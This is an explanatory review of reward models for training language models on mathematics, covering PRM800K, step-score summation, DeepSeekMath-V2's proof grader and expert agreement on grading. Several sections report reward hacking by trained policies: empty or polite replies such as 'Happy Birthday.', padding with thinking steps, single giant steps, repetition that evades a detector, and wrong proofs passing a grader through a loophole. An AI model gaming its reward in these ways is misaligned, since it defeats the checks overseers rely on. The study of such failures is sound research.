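On the mixture, accuracy reached about 80% at step 100 and fell to near zero by step 150, while the average score kept rising past 35. The team had used score thresholds between 1 and 7 to separate right answers from wrong ones. An average above 40 means that the policy was producing completions that scored far outside the range of ordinary solutions. The paper does not describe those completions.

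DeepSeek cited this failure as its reason for not using a learned reward on mathematics, and here it took fewer than 150 steps. The AceMath reward model was trained on problems with checkable answers, so problems with other kinds of answers were outside its training data. The way the team selected hard-to-verify problems may have made matters worse, because when the policy can rarely solve a problem, exploiting the reward model's mistakes may be the easiest way to a higher score. The settings listed for Qwen3-4B also include no KL penalty, so nothing in the objective kept the policy near its starting point.

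The collapse is difficult to square with the main results, where the policy trained on the same reward model and hard-to-verify problems scored 79.6% on MATH-500. The team probably took that figure from a checkpoint before the collapse, which would make the reward-model baseline look safer than it was. (That policy and the one trained on mixed problems also have identical scores on all four easy tests, which may be a copying error.)

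HERO's limits would not necessarily prevent such a collapse. When the checker rejects every answer in a group, HERO with standard GRPO follows the reward model without restraint, and such groups are probably common on hard-to-verify problems. Groups with both right and wrong answers protect the policy, because a wrong answer there still gets a lower reward than a right one, even if the reward model scores it highly. This protection would weaken as the policy got worse and fewer groups contained a right answer. HERO did not collapse in the reported results, but the paper plots its progress over training only for easy-to-verify problems.

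### What the reward model had learned to judge

The paper introduces reward models as a way to align a policy with human preferences, and describes graded scores as capturing qualities such as the clarity of the reasoning steps. However, AceMath-7B-RM was trained on whether final answers were correct. HERO therefore shows that a learned score can provide a useful continuous reward on problems that a checker also marks, but that score was not learned from human judgements.

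The team's own test of the reward model measures the same ability. On completions from step 250 of the easy-to-verify run, the team calculated how often a right completion scored higher than a wrong one in the same group. The average was 79% and the median 92%, but in 13.7% of the groups the reward model did little better or worse than chance. In a mixed group, HERO needs the reward model only to rank right solutions against each other and wrong solutions against each other, because the checker has already separated right from wrong. The paper does not measure how well the reward model does either. Its rankings among right solutions are particularly doubtful, because its training labels did not distinguish between them.

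An expert's preferences would carry more information in those comparisons, and HERO could use them without changing its formula. The tests would have to change, because all six count only correct final answers, so a policy that learned to write clearer proofs of the same results would score no higher. Tao and colleagues mention one method, by Peng and colleagues, that combines human preferences with correctness signals, but it adds the two directly and applies to agentic tasks instead of mathematics.

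## Human labels on each step of a solution: PRM800K and its use in training

HERO's reward model learned from final answers, but human judgements of mathematical reasoning already existed. In 2023 OpenAI published PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 labels, each one person's judgement of one step of a solution. A reward model trained on such labels, called a *process reward model*, scores every step instead of the whole completion. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used its process reward model only to choose among finished solutions, which the model did well. Later teams used process reward models as the training reward, and policies learned to exploit them.

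### How OpenAI collected the labels

A version of GPT-4, fine-tuned to write one step per line, produced solutions to problems from MATH, and human labelers rated each step. They labeled a step *neutral* if it was correct, reasonable in context and easy to verify, *positive* if it also moved the solution forward, and *negative* otherwise. A correct step could therefore be labeled negative if it was unreasonable or hard to verify. Comparing final answers with an answer key can't detect such flaws. The labelers could see the correct final answer but no worked solution, because Lightman and colleagues did not want to bias them toward one method.

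In a small first phase, labelers compared several possible next steps at each point, which was slow and repetitive. In the second phase, which produced about 95% of the labels, they worked through complete solutions, stopping at the first step they marked negative. In each of this phase's ten rounds, the team generated many solutions per problem, ranked them with its latest process reward model and sent labelers the highest-scoring ones that had a wrong final answer. Such a solution almost always contains a mistake that the reward model failed to detect, which makes its labels useful for training. Only 13% of the solutions in this phase ended correctly, compared with 85% in the first, but 74% of the labeled steps were correct. In a simulation with a large model in place of the labelers, a similar selection method needed about 2.6 times less data than random selection.

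OpenAI worked with the data company Scale and chose labelers by a test rather than by mathematical credentials. Researchers marked in advance which steps in 30 solutions a labeler could reasonably call wrong, and candidates had to agree with them at least 75% of the time. In each round, labelers received another 10 to 20 test problems without warning, and the team removed people whose performance fell too far. After discarding the test labels and unfinished work, the team had about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. To get that many problems, the team moved 4,500 of MATH's test problems into the training data. The remaining 500 test problems make up MATH-500, which later papers on reasoning use as a test.

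### Choosing among finished solutions

The process reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct, and the product of these probabilities is the solution's score. GPT-4 generated 1,860 solutions to each of the 500 test problems, and the highest-scoring solution was correct for 78.2% of the problems. Using the lowest step probability instead of the product gave nearly the same result, 77.6%.

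The process reward model was tested on 234 problems from recent examinations in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Choosing from 100 solutions to each problem, it picked a correct one 72.9% of the time. A reward model trained only on whether final answers were correct did so 63.8% of the time, and taking the most common answer worked 61.3% of the time. The two reward models were trained on different solutions, so the 9-point gap between them can't be attributed to the labels alone.

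Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a controlled comparison. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used the large process reward model to label solutions for training smaller reward models. When trained on identical solutions, the models that received step labels beat those that received only a right-or-wrong verdict, at every amount of data. Because the large model had learned from people's step labels, it could also reject solutions that reached the right answer by wrong reasoning. When it supplied the right-or-wrong verdicts, rejecting any solution with a faulty step, the resulting reward models were noticeably better than those trained on an answer checker's verdicts.

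Choosing among solutions is a much easier test for a reward model than training a policy. The generator stays fixed during selection, so the reward model only has to rank 1,860 ordinary attempts. A strange completion that GPT-4 writes once in a million attempts has about a 0.2% chance of being among them, so badly overrating it would rarely matter. In reinforcement learning, the policy may produce hundreds of thousands of completions, and if the strange one appears and earns a high reward, the next update makes it more common. Lightman and colleagues deliberately left reinforcement learning out of their study.

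### Why adding up step scores fails

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a process reward model with seven billion parameters on PRM800K, so the scores in their experiments come from human labels. An older DeepSeek model generated 1,024 solutions for each problem, and the reward model picked a correct one for 62.6% of MATH problems. Choosing the most common answer was correct for 57.4% of problems, and a single attempt was correct for 42.4%.

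The standard way to credit a step in reinforcement learning is to add up the rewards from that step to the end. The table shows these credits for a failed solution from the paper, before the algorithm subtracts the average of the other completions. The model wrote three steps of preliminary thinking and then six solution steps, four of which received negative scores from the reward model.

| Step | Kind | Score | Credit from the sum | Credit from the minimum |
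|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | thinking | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.66 |
| 2 | thinking | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.66 |
| 3 | thinking | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.66 |
| 4 | solution | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.66 |
| 5 | solution | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.66 |
| 6 | solution | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.58 |
| 7 | solution | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.58 |
| 8 | solution | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.01 |
| 9 | solution | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.01 |

When the step scores are summed, this failure teaches the policy to write more thinking steps and fewer solution steps. The thinking steps get large positive credits, and the solution steps get negative ones, including step 4, which scored 0.90. Stopping after step 3 would have raised the total from 2.54 to 2.71. The sum also rewards length, because every extra step with a positive score adds to it. Ten harmless remarks at 0.9 each add up to more than a correct solution in five steps. The product of probabilities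 that OpenAI used to choose between solutions favors shorter ones, because it can only fall as a solution gets longer.

Cheng and colleagues make the reward depend on the worst step instead. They replace each score $r_i$ with

$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

and add up the new scores in the usual way. When $T$ is close to zero, the lowest score gets nearly all the weight, so each step up to the worst one receives roughly the minimum and later steps receive almost nothing. The last column of the table uses $T = 0.1$, the value in their experiments. Every step up to the worst mistake now becomes less likely, much as it would if an answer checker had marked the whole attempt wrong. The credit also stays within the range of a single score, however many steps the policy writes.

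With summed rewards, training collapsed around step 25, and by step 80 the policy's average on five mathematics tests had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%. Giving a tenth of the problems an answer-checked reward did not prevent the collapse. With the minimum reward, training stayed stable for at least 200 steps.

### How policies exploited the scores

The sum produced the failure that the table would lead us to expect. Policies learned to write thinking steps without solving the problem.

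The team ran into a different failure when it subtracted a baseline for each step from the rewards, instead of one for each token. The baseline was the average step reward in the other completions, so a completion with twice as many steps had about twice as much subtracted, even if its total reward was the same. The policy learned to put everything into one enormous step, which defeats the purpose of scoring steps.

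The most persistent failure was a completion with no reasoning, such as "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or an empty reply. The reward model processes text from left to right, so its score for a polite sentence can't depend on whether a solution follows. Cheng and colleagues attribute the failure to this design. Using the minimum probably contributes too, because it removes the reward for adding steps but still rewards omitting risky ones. Ending the table's failed solution after step 3 would raise its minimum from −0.70 to 0.75.

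The labels may also have contributed. PRM800K distinguishes steps that make progress from steps that are only unobjectionable, but Cheng and colleagues followed OpenAI's method and trained their model to sort steps into two classes. OpenAI counted neutral steps as good when choosing among solutions, where counting them as bad would have lowered the result by less than a point. If Cheng and colleagues did the same, their reward model was not trained to give harmless remarks a low score. Scoring progress might have helped more in training than it did in choosing among solutions. A judge who reads the complete answer would also notice that the solution is missing, which is one advantage of grading whole proofs, as DeepSeek later did.

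Every run that relied on step scores alone ended in reward hacking. In the run that Cheng and colleagues describe, it began around training step 270, when the step scores rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. This happened even though the objective included a small KL penalty.

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) also reports reward hacking with a newer kind of step scorer, trained without step labels. The hacking began substantially later than with a conventionally supervised scorer, but a seven-billion-parameter policy still ended up writing a single step and stopping. When the researchers kept the conventional training procedure but replaced the labels with the new scorer's own, the trivial replies disappeared. The policy still hacked the reward, now by putting a full solution into one long step.

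### With and without answer-checked problems

Cheng and colleagues compared three rewards on about 8,000 of the harder MATH problems, using the minimum for the step scores. One run used only step scores and another only an answer checker. The third used step scores throughout and added the checker's verdict on a random tenth of the problems. The figures are average accuracies on five mathematics tests, in percent:

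| Starting model | Before training | Step scores | Checker | Step scores, plus checker on 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

Step scores alone did about as well as the checker. This is the best evidence so far that scores learned from people can improve mathematical reasoning through training, with two qualifications. First, the team reports the best checkpoint of each run, and someone training on problems without an answer key would have no easy way to identify that checkpoint, which comes before reward hacking begins. Second, the reward model benefited from answer keys. The labelers knew the right answers, and PRM800K covers 12,000 of the MATH problems, nearly all of them, so the reward model had probably been trained on labelled solutions to most of the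 problems used to train the policy.

The mixture did best with all three models. Its largest lead, with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, comes mostly from one test of 40 competition problems, where it scored 82.5% and the other two policies each scored 60.0%. Without that test, the averages are 46.0% for the mixture, 45.4% for step scores and 45.3% for the checker. With the other two models, the mixture still leads by 2.5 to 3.5 points without that test. More usefully, 800 answer-checked problems kept training about as stable as it was with the checker alone. An empty reply can get a good score from the step scorer but fails the checker, so the policy loses reward on those 800 problems if it starts giving empty replies.

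This protection has limits. When the team doubled the weight of the step scores in a mixed run, training collapsed at step 365. The policy had started to produce long, highly repetitive completions that happened to contain the right answer, and the checker accepted them. The step scorer could in principle have given them low scores, but its training data contained nothing like them. Accuracy had crashed five updates after the first of these completions. Treating detected repetition as a wrong answer helped little, because the policy learned to produce forms of repetition that the detector missed.

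### What step scores cost

Cheng and colleagues report that runs with step scores needed about 30% as many training steps as runs with the checker to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500. That figure doesn't account for the compute used per training step, which includes running a second model over every completion.

Singh and colleagues show that such a comparison can be misleading. In 1,668 runs on six small models, they gave competing methods the same amount of compute. Their main step reward needs no human labels. It is based on how often sampled continuations reach the right answer. The policy writes four continuations from each of five cuts in a completion. If one in four succeeds from the start of a segment and three in four succeed from its end, the segment earns 0.5.

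This step reward had a small lead over plain GRPO after equal numbers of updates, but that comparison doesn't account for the continuations, which made up 91% of the text the policy generated. The same number of generated tokens allowed 584 updates with plain GRPO and only 50 with the step reward, which ended 14.3 points behind. In a repeat with twelve new random seeds, it ended 14.9 points behind.

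Most of this deficit does not carry over to human-trained scorers, which need no continuations. Using one continuation per cut instead of four reduced it to 6.8 points. The study's closest equivalent to a human-trained scorer is a *critic*, a simple regression that predicts from the policy's internal state whether the attempt will succeed. At equal tokens, one version ended 0.4 points behind plain GRPO and another 0.7 points ahead. But fitting the critic added almost a quarter to the training time, and at equal time the two versions were behind by 1.2 and 0.7 points respectively. A scorer with seven billion parameters would be slower than this regression, and OpenAI's kind of scorer also requires paying people, though only once.

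The study also found that giving a step reward too much weight can lower accuracy. In one set of runs, the team compared the direction of the step reward's updates with the direction that would best improve accuracy, counting only the part that grading whole completions can't supply. The two stayed almost perfectly aligned throughout, with a cosine of at least 0.97, but accuracy still fell from 25% to 12% when the step reward had a high weight. The team suspects over-optimisation. If a nearly unbiased step reward can lower accuracy, an accurate human-trained one could too.

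None of the scorers in Singh and colleagues' experiments learned from human step labels, so the study doesn't measure how useful those labels are. A critic predicts whether a particular policy will succeed, while a labeler judges whether the step is sound. The study also covers only problems with numeric answers and models of up to four billion parameters. Human-trained scorers would be most useful on problems without an answer key, where neither continuations nor GRPO with a checker is an option.

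### Errors in automatic step labels

Continuations can also replace human labelers in making the training data for a process reward model. A common rule calls a step correct if at least one of several continuations reaches the right answer. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, tested labels of this kind against the human labels in part of PRM800K. With seven different models writing the continuations, the automatic labels matched the human ones on only 61% to 67% of steps. (About 73% of the steps in PRM800K as a whole are correct, so calling every step correct might have done better, unless the tested part contained more errors.)

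The rule fails because it measures what the model does after the step. If a step is wrong but the model corrects the mistake in 10% of its continuations, at least one of eight continuations will succeed with probability $1 - 0.9^8$, or 57%, and the step will count as correct. If a step is right but the rest of the problem is so hard that only 5% of continuations succeed, all eight will fail with probability $0.95^8$, or 66%, and the step will count as wrong. Using a stronger model reduces the second kind of error but can increase the first, because stronger models are better at correcting mistakes. In Xie and colleagues' test, a general model with 32 billion parameters matched the human labels on 63% of steps, no better than much smaller mathematics models.

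Such errors also make a reward model harder to train. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) works this out for labels that flip at random with probability $\eta$. If the best possible model gives a step a probability $q$ of being correct, the average squared size of the correction from one label is proportional to

$$(1 - 4\eta)\,q(1-q) + \eta$$

For a fairly clear case with $q = 0.95$, this is 0.048 when the labels are clean and 0.129 when 10% of them flip, so the corrections become much noisier. At $q = 0.5$ the flips make no difference. Random errors therefore do the most harm where the right label should have been obvious. But errors from continuations depend on which mistakes the model can repair, so they are not really random, and more data of the same kind won't average them out.

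Xie and colleagues remove some of the errors by using a language model to look for continuations that succeeded only by correcting the step in question. Agreement with the human labels rose to 67–71%. They then retrained the reward model several times, softening labels that differed sharply from its predictions. In one example, a solution treated 481 as prime, although it is 13 × 37. The reward model trained on the raw labels gave this step 89 out of 100, and the final one gave it 36.

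Other automatic labels come closer to human judgement, on different tasks. In *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment* (2026), researchers inspected 450 labels on steps in writing software tests and corrected 46 of them, or 10%. They could see the automatic labels while judging, which may have made them more inclined to agree. *PRO-Step* (2026), which studies systems that search for documents before answering, takes its labels directly from a language model. The researchers' own labels agreed with these on 84% of steps in 50 attempts. A second, more capable model also checked the labels. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, its agreement with them was 0.82 for answers, 0.52 for searches and only 0.12 for reasoning steps, which were judged on whether they added anything new and useful.

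### Human labels compared

All these figures are calculated as if the human labels were correct, but PRM800K has errors too. OpenAI let labelers start work if they agreed with the researchers on at least 75% of the test problems. The test had only 30 problems, so someone whose true rate of agreement was 65% would still pass about one time in eight. Later checks and training presumably improved on this, and OpenAI picked solutions whose mistakes were hard to spot, so the threshold is not an estimate of the dataset's error rate. Still, some of the 33% to 39% disagreement with automatic labels may come from human mistakes.

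A fairer comparison uses a test that neither kind of label produced. ProcessBench asks a reward model to find the first mistake in a solution, or to recognise that there is none. Its score, F1, is high only if the model does well on both faulty and correct solutions. The first four reward models below all started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

| Training labels | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Human labels from PRM800K (Cheng and colleagues) | 57.5 |
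| Continuations, uncorrected (Xie and colleagues) | 30.4 |
| Continuations, self-corrections removed | 44.3 |
| Continuations, self-corrections removed and labels revised in training | 57.4 |
| Continuations, filtered, about 1.5 million examples (Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B) | 73.5 |

Human labels produced a far better reward model than raw automatic ones, even though Xie and colleagues had about 128,000 automatically labelled solutions and OpenAI had only 75,000 labelled by people. Cleaning the automatic labels closed the gap, and the Qwen team's much larger filtered set produced a much better model than the human labels did. Human labels are therefore no longer clearly the best option for finding mistakes in mathematics with known answers.

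This comparison does not show which labels would make the better training reward. Xie and colleagues did no reinforcement learning, and ProcessBench consists of real attempts at problems, which are more like the solutions people labelled than the replies policies learn to write to raise their reward. The reward model with an F1 of 57.5 also gave high scores to "Happy Birthday."

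## Proofs graded by experts: DeepSeekMath-V2

Experts can also grade a solution as a whole, as judges do at mathematics competitions. DeepSeek used such grades to train a proof-writing model, which it released in November 2025 (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeekMath-V2*). Experts scored proofs, a grader model learned to reproduce the scores, and the grader then supplied the proof-writing model's reward. Of the projects described so far, this one comes closest to using expert judgement as a graded reward for reasoning. The experts scored proofs one at a time instead of comparing them, so the grader is a reward model but not a preference model.

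### Right answers with faulty proofs

An answer checker can't grade a problem that only asks for a proof. Even when a problem has a final answer, a policy can reach it through faulty logic or two mistakes that cancel out. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov et al., 2025) reports how often this happens on 112 recent competition problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini gave the right final answer about equally often. When experts also required a valid proof, accuracy fell by 8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and almost 30% for o3.

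### Training the grader

Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a competition mathematics website, favouring olympiads and recent problems that ask for a proof. One of DeepSeek's general models wrote proofs and revised them over several rounds. Experts then scored a random sample of the proofs. Complete and rigorous proofs got 1, generally sound proofs with minor errors or omitted details got 0.5, and proofs with a fatal error or a severe gap got 0. A proof that relied on a published result without proving it could not get 1.

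The grader is a language model that reads the problem and the proof, writes an analysis of any faults, and then gives a score. It has no reference solution to compare the proof with. The team trained it with GRPO and the reward

$$R = F\,\big(1 - |s' - s|\big)$$

where $s$ is the expert's score, $s'$ is the grader's, and $F$ is 1 if the analysis has the required format and 0 otherwise. When the right score is uncertain, this reward favours the middle. Giving 0.5 guarantees at least half the reward, and it is the best choice unless 0 or 1 is more than 50% likely. A score of 0.5 can therefore mean either that the proof has a minor flaw or that the grader could not tell whether a flaw was fatal.

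The reward also ignores the reasons. A grader that correctly gives a bad proof 0 earns full marks even if the fault it describes does not exist. To prevent this, experts also scored the quality of some of the grader's analyses, and the team trained a model to reproduce those scores. DeepSeek calls this second check *meta-verification*. Its result $M$, which is again 0, 0.5 or 1, multiplies the grader's reward:

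$$R = F\,\big(1 - |s' - s|\big)\,M$$

With the second check, the grader earns 0 instead of 1 when it gives the right score but invents the reason. On held-out proofs, the average quality of its analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate. However, the quality figures came from the second check, whose judgements the grader had trained on, so experts might have found a smaller improvement.

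Under the second check's written rules, an analysis that finds no faults counts as reasonable even if the proof has obvious errors. Only the comparison with the expert's score penalises the grader for missing an error.

The paper does not state how many proofs the experts scored or how often the grader agrees with them. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a later project, gives some idea of the scale. Its team trained a similar grader for university-level proofs on about 2,000 expert annotations. Many of those proofs had errors, which could have taught the grader to reject proofs too often, so the team added about 1,200 repaired proofs that other models had accepted.

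### Credit for admitting a flaw

DeepSeek's policy starts as a copy of the grader. It writes a proof, followed by its own analysis and score. If $s$ is now the grader's score for the proof and $s'$ the policy's own, the reward is

$$R = F\,\big(0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|)\,M\big)$$

With the format correct, some possible outcomes are:

| Grader's score | Policy's own score | $M$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
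| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.76 + 0.24 = 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.5, for an invented fault | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5, naming the real fault | 1 | 0.38 + 0.24 = 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1, reporting no fault | 1 | 0.38 + 0.12 = 0.50 |
| 0 | 0, naming the fatal fault | 1 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1, reporting no fault | 1 | 0.00 |

A proof with a fatal error earns 0.24 if the model admits the error and nothing if it claims success. The weights also ensure that self-assessment can't raise a proof's reward above that of a proof with a higher grade. A failed proof can earn at most 0.24, a slightly flawed one between 0.38 and 0.62, and a sound one at least 0.76.

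If all the proofs in a group fail, the credit for honesty can determine the advantages. With rewards of 0.24, 0, 0 and 0, GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation gives the honest completion the same advantage that a group's only sound proof would get. The update then reinforces the failed proof along with the admission that it failed.

The reward for honest self-grading is based on agreement with the grader, so it encourages honesty only when the grader is right. If the grader misses a fatal error and gives a proof a score of 1, a policy that claims full marks gets a reward of 1.00, while one that correctly gives itself 0 gets only 0.76.

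### Labelling harder proofs with less human work

As the policy improved, its errors became subtler, and experts needed longer to find them. DeepSeek first had the grader produce several analyses of each proof, so that experts could review suspected faults instead of searching from scratch. It then automated the review. The grader analyses a proof many times, and repeated runs of the second check vote on each analysis that reports a fault. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score are upheld, that score becomes the label. If no reported fault is upheld, the label is 1. DeepSeek discards the remaining proofs or sends them to experts.

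This procedure entirely replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues write that its labels agreed well with experts' judgements, but they give no figure.

Repetition helps with errors that the grader finds only occasionally. If one analysis in ten finds a certain error, 64 independent analyses have a 99.9% chance of finding it at least once. But if the grader never detects a certain kind of error, the proof gets a label of 1 however many times it is analysed, and the next grader learns to accept that error too.

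### Competition results and who marked them

For the hardest problems, DeepSeek combined the model with a large search. The search starts with 64 proofs of each problem and 64 analyses of each proof. In every round, it takes the 64 best proofs and pairs each with eight analyses, preferably ones that found faults. The model then writes a revised proof for each proof-analysis pair. The search stops after 16 rounds, or earlier if a proof passes all 64 analyses.

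DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). On the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, it solved four of six and got partial credit on a fifth. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the top human score was 90. Mathematical experts marked the highest-scoring proofs for DeepSeek, so these are not official competition results.

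DeepSeek also tested its model on IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 problems with marking guidelines from *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025). On the harder half, DeepSeek's model scored 61.9%, compared with 65.7% for the Google model that had reached gold-medal level at the IMO. Each company's own experts marked its model's proofs, so a gap of 4 points on 30 problems is weak evidence that Google's model is better.

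In another comparison, on 91 of DeepSeek's own problems, its model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every branch of mathematics tested. But DeepSeek's grader scored the proofs, and only DeepSeek's model had trained against that grader.

Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) ran a more independent test in *QED-Nano*, using Gemini 3 Pro to judge single attempts from each model. DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 57.9% on IMO-ProofBench, close to Gemini 3 Pro's 58.7% and well above the 43.1% of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. DeepSeek's model can therefore write good proofs without the search, and a judge other than its own grader rates them highly.

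### What the expert labels contributed

Shao and colleagues did not train a version with fewer expert labels or none, so their results can't separate the effect of the labels from the effects of the large base model, the reinforcement learning or the search. Other teams' experiments give a rough idea of each one's effect.

Search makes a large difference on hard problems, but it is expensive. Dang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Escaping the Cognitive Well* that DeepSeek's search could cost $3,000 per problem. Their much cheaper search raised the score of DeepSeek-V3.2, a general model, from 15.2% to 66.7% on the harder half of IMO-ProofBench. A model marked those proofs, so the result isn't strictly comparable with the 61.9% from experts, and V3.2 may also have had some training on proofs. Still, a general model with a good search appears to come close to the specialised one.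 Qu and colleagues also applied DeepSeek's style of search to their own four-billion-parameter model, which raised its IMO-ProofBench score from 40.0% to 54.0% using 17 times as many tokens.

Training on human labels improves a grader. Dekoninck and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model on their experts' verdicts, and its accuracy at judging proofs rose from 70.7% to 83.8%. A majority vote over five attempts raised it to 88.1%, level with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The test proofs came from the same collection as the training proofs. The trained model was less accurate on other kinds of proofs, but still more accurate than the original.

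Whether the policy needs a grader trained on experts' labels is less clear. Qu and colleagues used reinforcement learning in which a small general model, GPT-OSS-20B, graded proofs from 0 to 7 using a marking scheme that Gemini 3 Pro wrote for each problem. The policy's score rose from 33.3% to 44.9% on ProofBench, another set of competition problems, but barely changed on IMO-ProofBench (39.5% to 40.0%). However, the policy had first learned to imitate 7,500 proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2, which almost doubled its IMO-ProofBench score from 20.4%. Through those proofs, the policy may have learned some of what DeepSeek's experts taught their grader.

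### How well expert graders agree

A grader can only be as good as the scores it learns from. Three collections of model-written or deliberately damaged proofs include scores by more than one expert:

| Collection | Proofs | Scale | Agreement between experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dekoninck and colleagues | 5,062 | right or wrong | 90.4% identical |
| ProofBench | 435 | 0 to 7 | 87.5% within one point |
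| Trojan-Bench | 48 | 0 to 7 | 58% identical, 85% within one point |

In the first collection, two judges graded about a tenth of the proofs. If each judge errs with probability $p$ and the errors are independent, they agree with probability $(1-p)^2 + p^2$. Setting this to the observed agreement rate of 0.904 gives $p \approx 5\%$. The true error rate may be higher, because most disagreements arose when one judge overlooked an error, and both judges may miss errors that are hard to see.

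Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) introduced ProofBench in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*. Their experts practised together beforehand and used a marking scheme for each problem. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) made the Trojan-Bench proofs by planting errors in sound solutions, choosing each error to deduct a certain number of points. Their experts agreed within one point about as often as Ma and colleagues' did, but gave different scores to 42% of the proofs.

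Graders therefore disagree more on finer scales. DeepSeek's three-level scale avoided disputes over whether a proof deserves a 3 or a 4, while still giving GRPO more information than a right-or-wrong verdict would.

### Scores or comparisons

DeepSeek did not try comparing proofs with each other, but two studies of choosing the best proof give some evidence on whether that would have worked better. In one, Dekoninck and colleagues had o4-mini write eight proofs for each of a set of hard problems and then choose among them. A proof picked at random was right 26% of the time. Choosing by a verdict or a score from 0 to 7 for each proof raised this to about 36%. Comparing proofs in pairs and fitting the Bradley-Terry model to the results raised it to 47%.

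Ma and colleagues found the opposite with a grader that had a reference solution and a marking scheme, and that combined several gradings of each proof. The proofs it chose from sets of 16 averaged 4.14 points out of 7. This was better than a knockout tournament of comparisons and not far below the 4.62 that choosing by experts' scores would have given. Proofs chosen by a simple right-or-wrong grader averaged only 2.48. Comparisons seem to help when the judge has no clear standard, and a marking scheme may supply one. Neither study trained a policy, so they don't show which is the better reward.

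### Where model graders go wrong

With five votes, GPT-5 correctly judged 90.8% of Dekoninck and colleagues' proofs as right or wrong, about as often as one expert agrees with another. Models match experts less well on harder proofs and finer grading scales. None of the 20 models that Ospanov and colleagues tested agreed with the experts as well as the experts agreed with each other. Luong and colleagues asked models to sort 1,000 proofs into four grades without a reference solution, and the best model, o3, chose the experts' grade for 54.0%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given reference solutions and guidelines, still made mistakes on single proofs, but averaging hid them, and its average scores for whole models correlated with the experts' at 0.93 to 0.96.

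Kong and colleagues had experts annotate 888 university-level proofs, selected because a model had found them hard to judge. They also tested whether each grader's reasons matched the experts':

| Grader | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for sound reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
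| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

Missed errors are the main weakness. The drop in the last column reflects the many correct rejections that come with wrong or incomplete reasons, a problem DeepSeek's second check addresses. Kong and colleagues trained their own grader by rewarding it for matching the experts' analysis, including the errors the experts had found. Unlike DeepSeek's second check, this also penalises an analysis that overlooks an error.

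Model graders are more lenient without a reference solution or marking scheme. In Ma and colleagues' tests, o3 without either aid overscored proofs by an average of 0.9 points, and GPT-4o by 2.6. With both aids, o3's average error fell from 1.68 points to 0.96. *RefGrader* (2025) also reports substantially better grading with reference solutions. DeepSeek chose not to use these aids so that its grader could eventually work on open problems.

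Model graders also reject sound proofs. Luong and colleagues found that their grader penalized correct but unconventional solutions, and *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes pedantic objections to valid research-level proofs. A stricter checker in that study caught the fatal flaw in all ten invalid proofs but accepted only eight of eleven valid ones. It objected, for example, that a matrix could have zeros on its diagonal, while the human expert had followed usual practice and assumed it had none.

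Models are often worst at judging their own work. In Dekoninck and colleagues' tests, o3's verdicts were right for 76.9% of its own proofs and for 85% to 88% of those by other models. DeepSeek saw something similar before it added the self-assessment reward. Its policy would rate its proofs as correct even when the separate grader easily found flaws in them.

### Whether the grader withstood optimisation

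In earlier cases, policies exploited the learned rewards within a few hundred steps. Shao and colleagues report no collapse of this kind, but they don't state how long they trained or compare the grader's scores with experts' scores during training. The finished proofs are the best evidence of whether the policy learned to fool the grader. If it had, experts would have rejected some proofs that passed all 64 analyses. The team reports that the proofs of fully solved problems passed every analysis, and that on the other problems the model usually identified the real faults. This is reassuring, but it covers only a few dozen problems.

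There are several possible reasons. The grader reads the whole proof before scoring it, so replies such as "Happy Birthday" should get 0. DeepSeek also retrained the grader in every round on proofs that were hard for it to grade, which could fix a weakness the policy exploited in one round before the next began. Soundness is also a narrower target than helpfulness, and experts agree fairly well on whether a proof is sound. The paper doesn't test which of these mattered.

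A grader that reads the whole proof can still pass a wrong one. Dang and colleagues describe an earlier system in which Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote proofs, graded them and revised them until they passed. On 28 of 30 hard problems, it produced a proof that got full marks in five separate gradings, but most of these proofs were completely wrong. The team traced the undeserved marks to a loophole in the grader's instructions. Five gradings with the same loophole give little more protection than one. The same problem limits how much DeepSeek's 64 analyses can guarantee.

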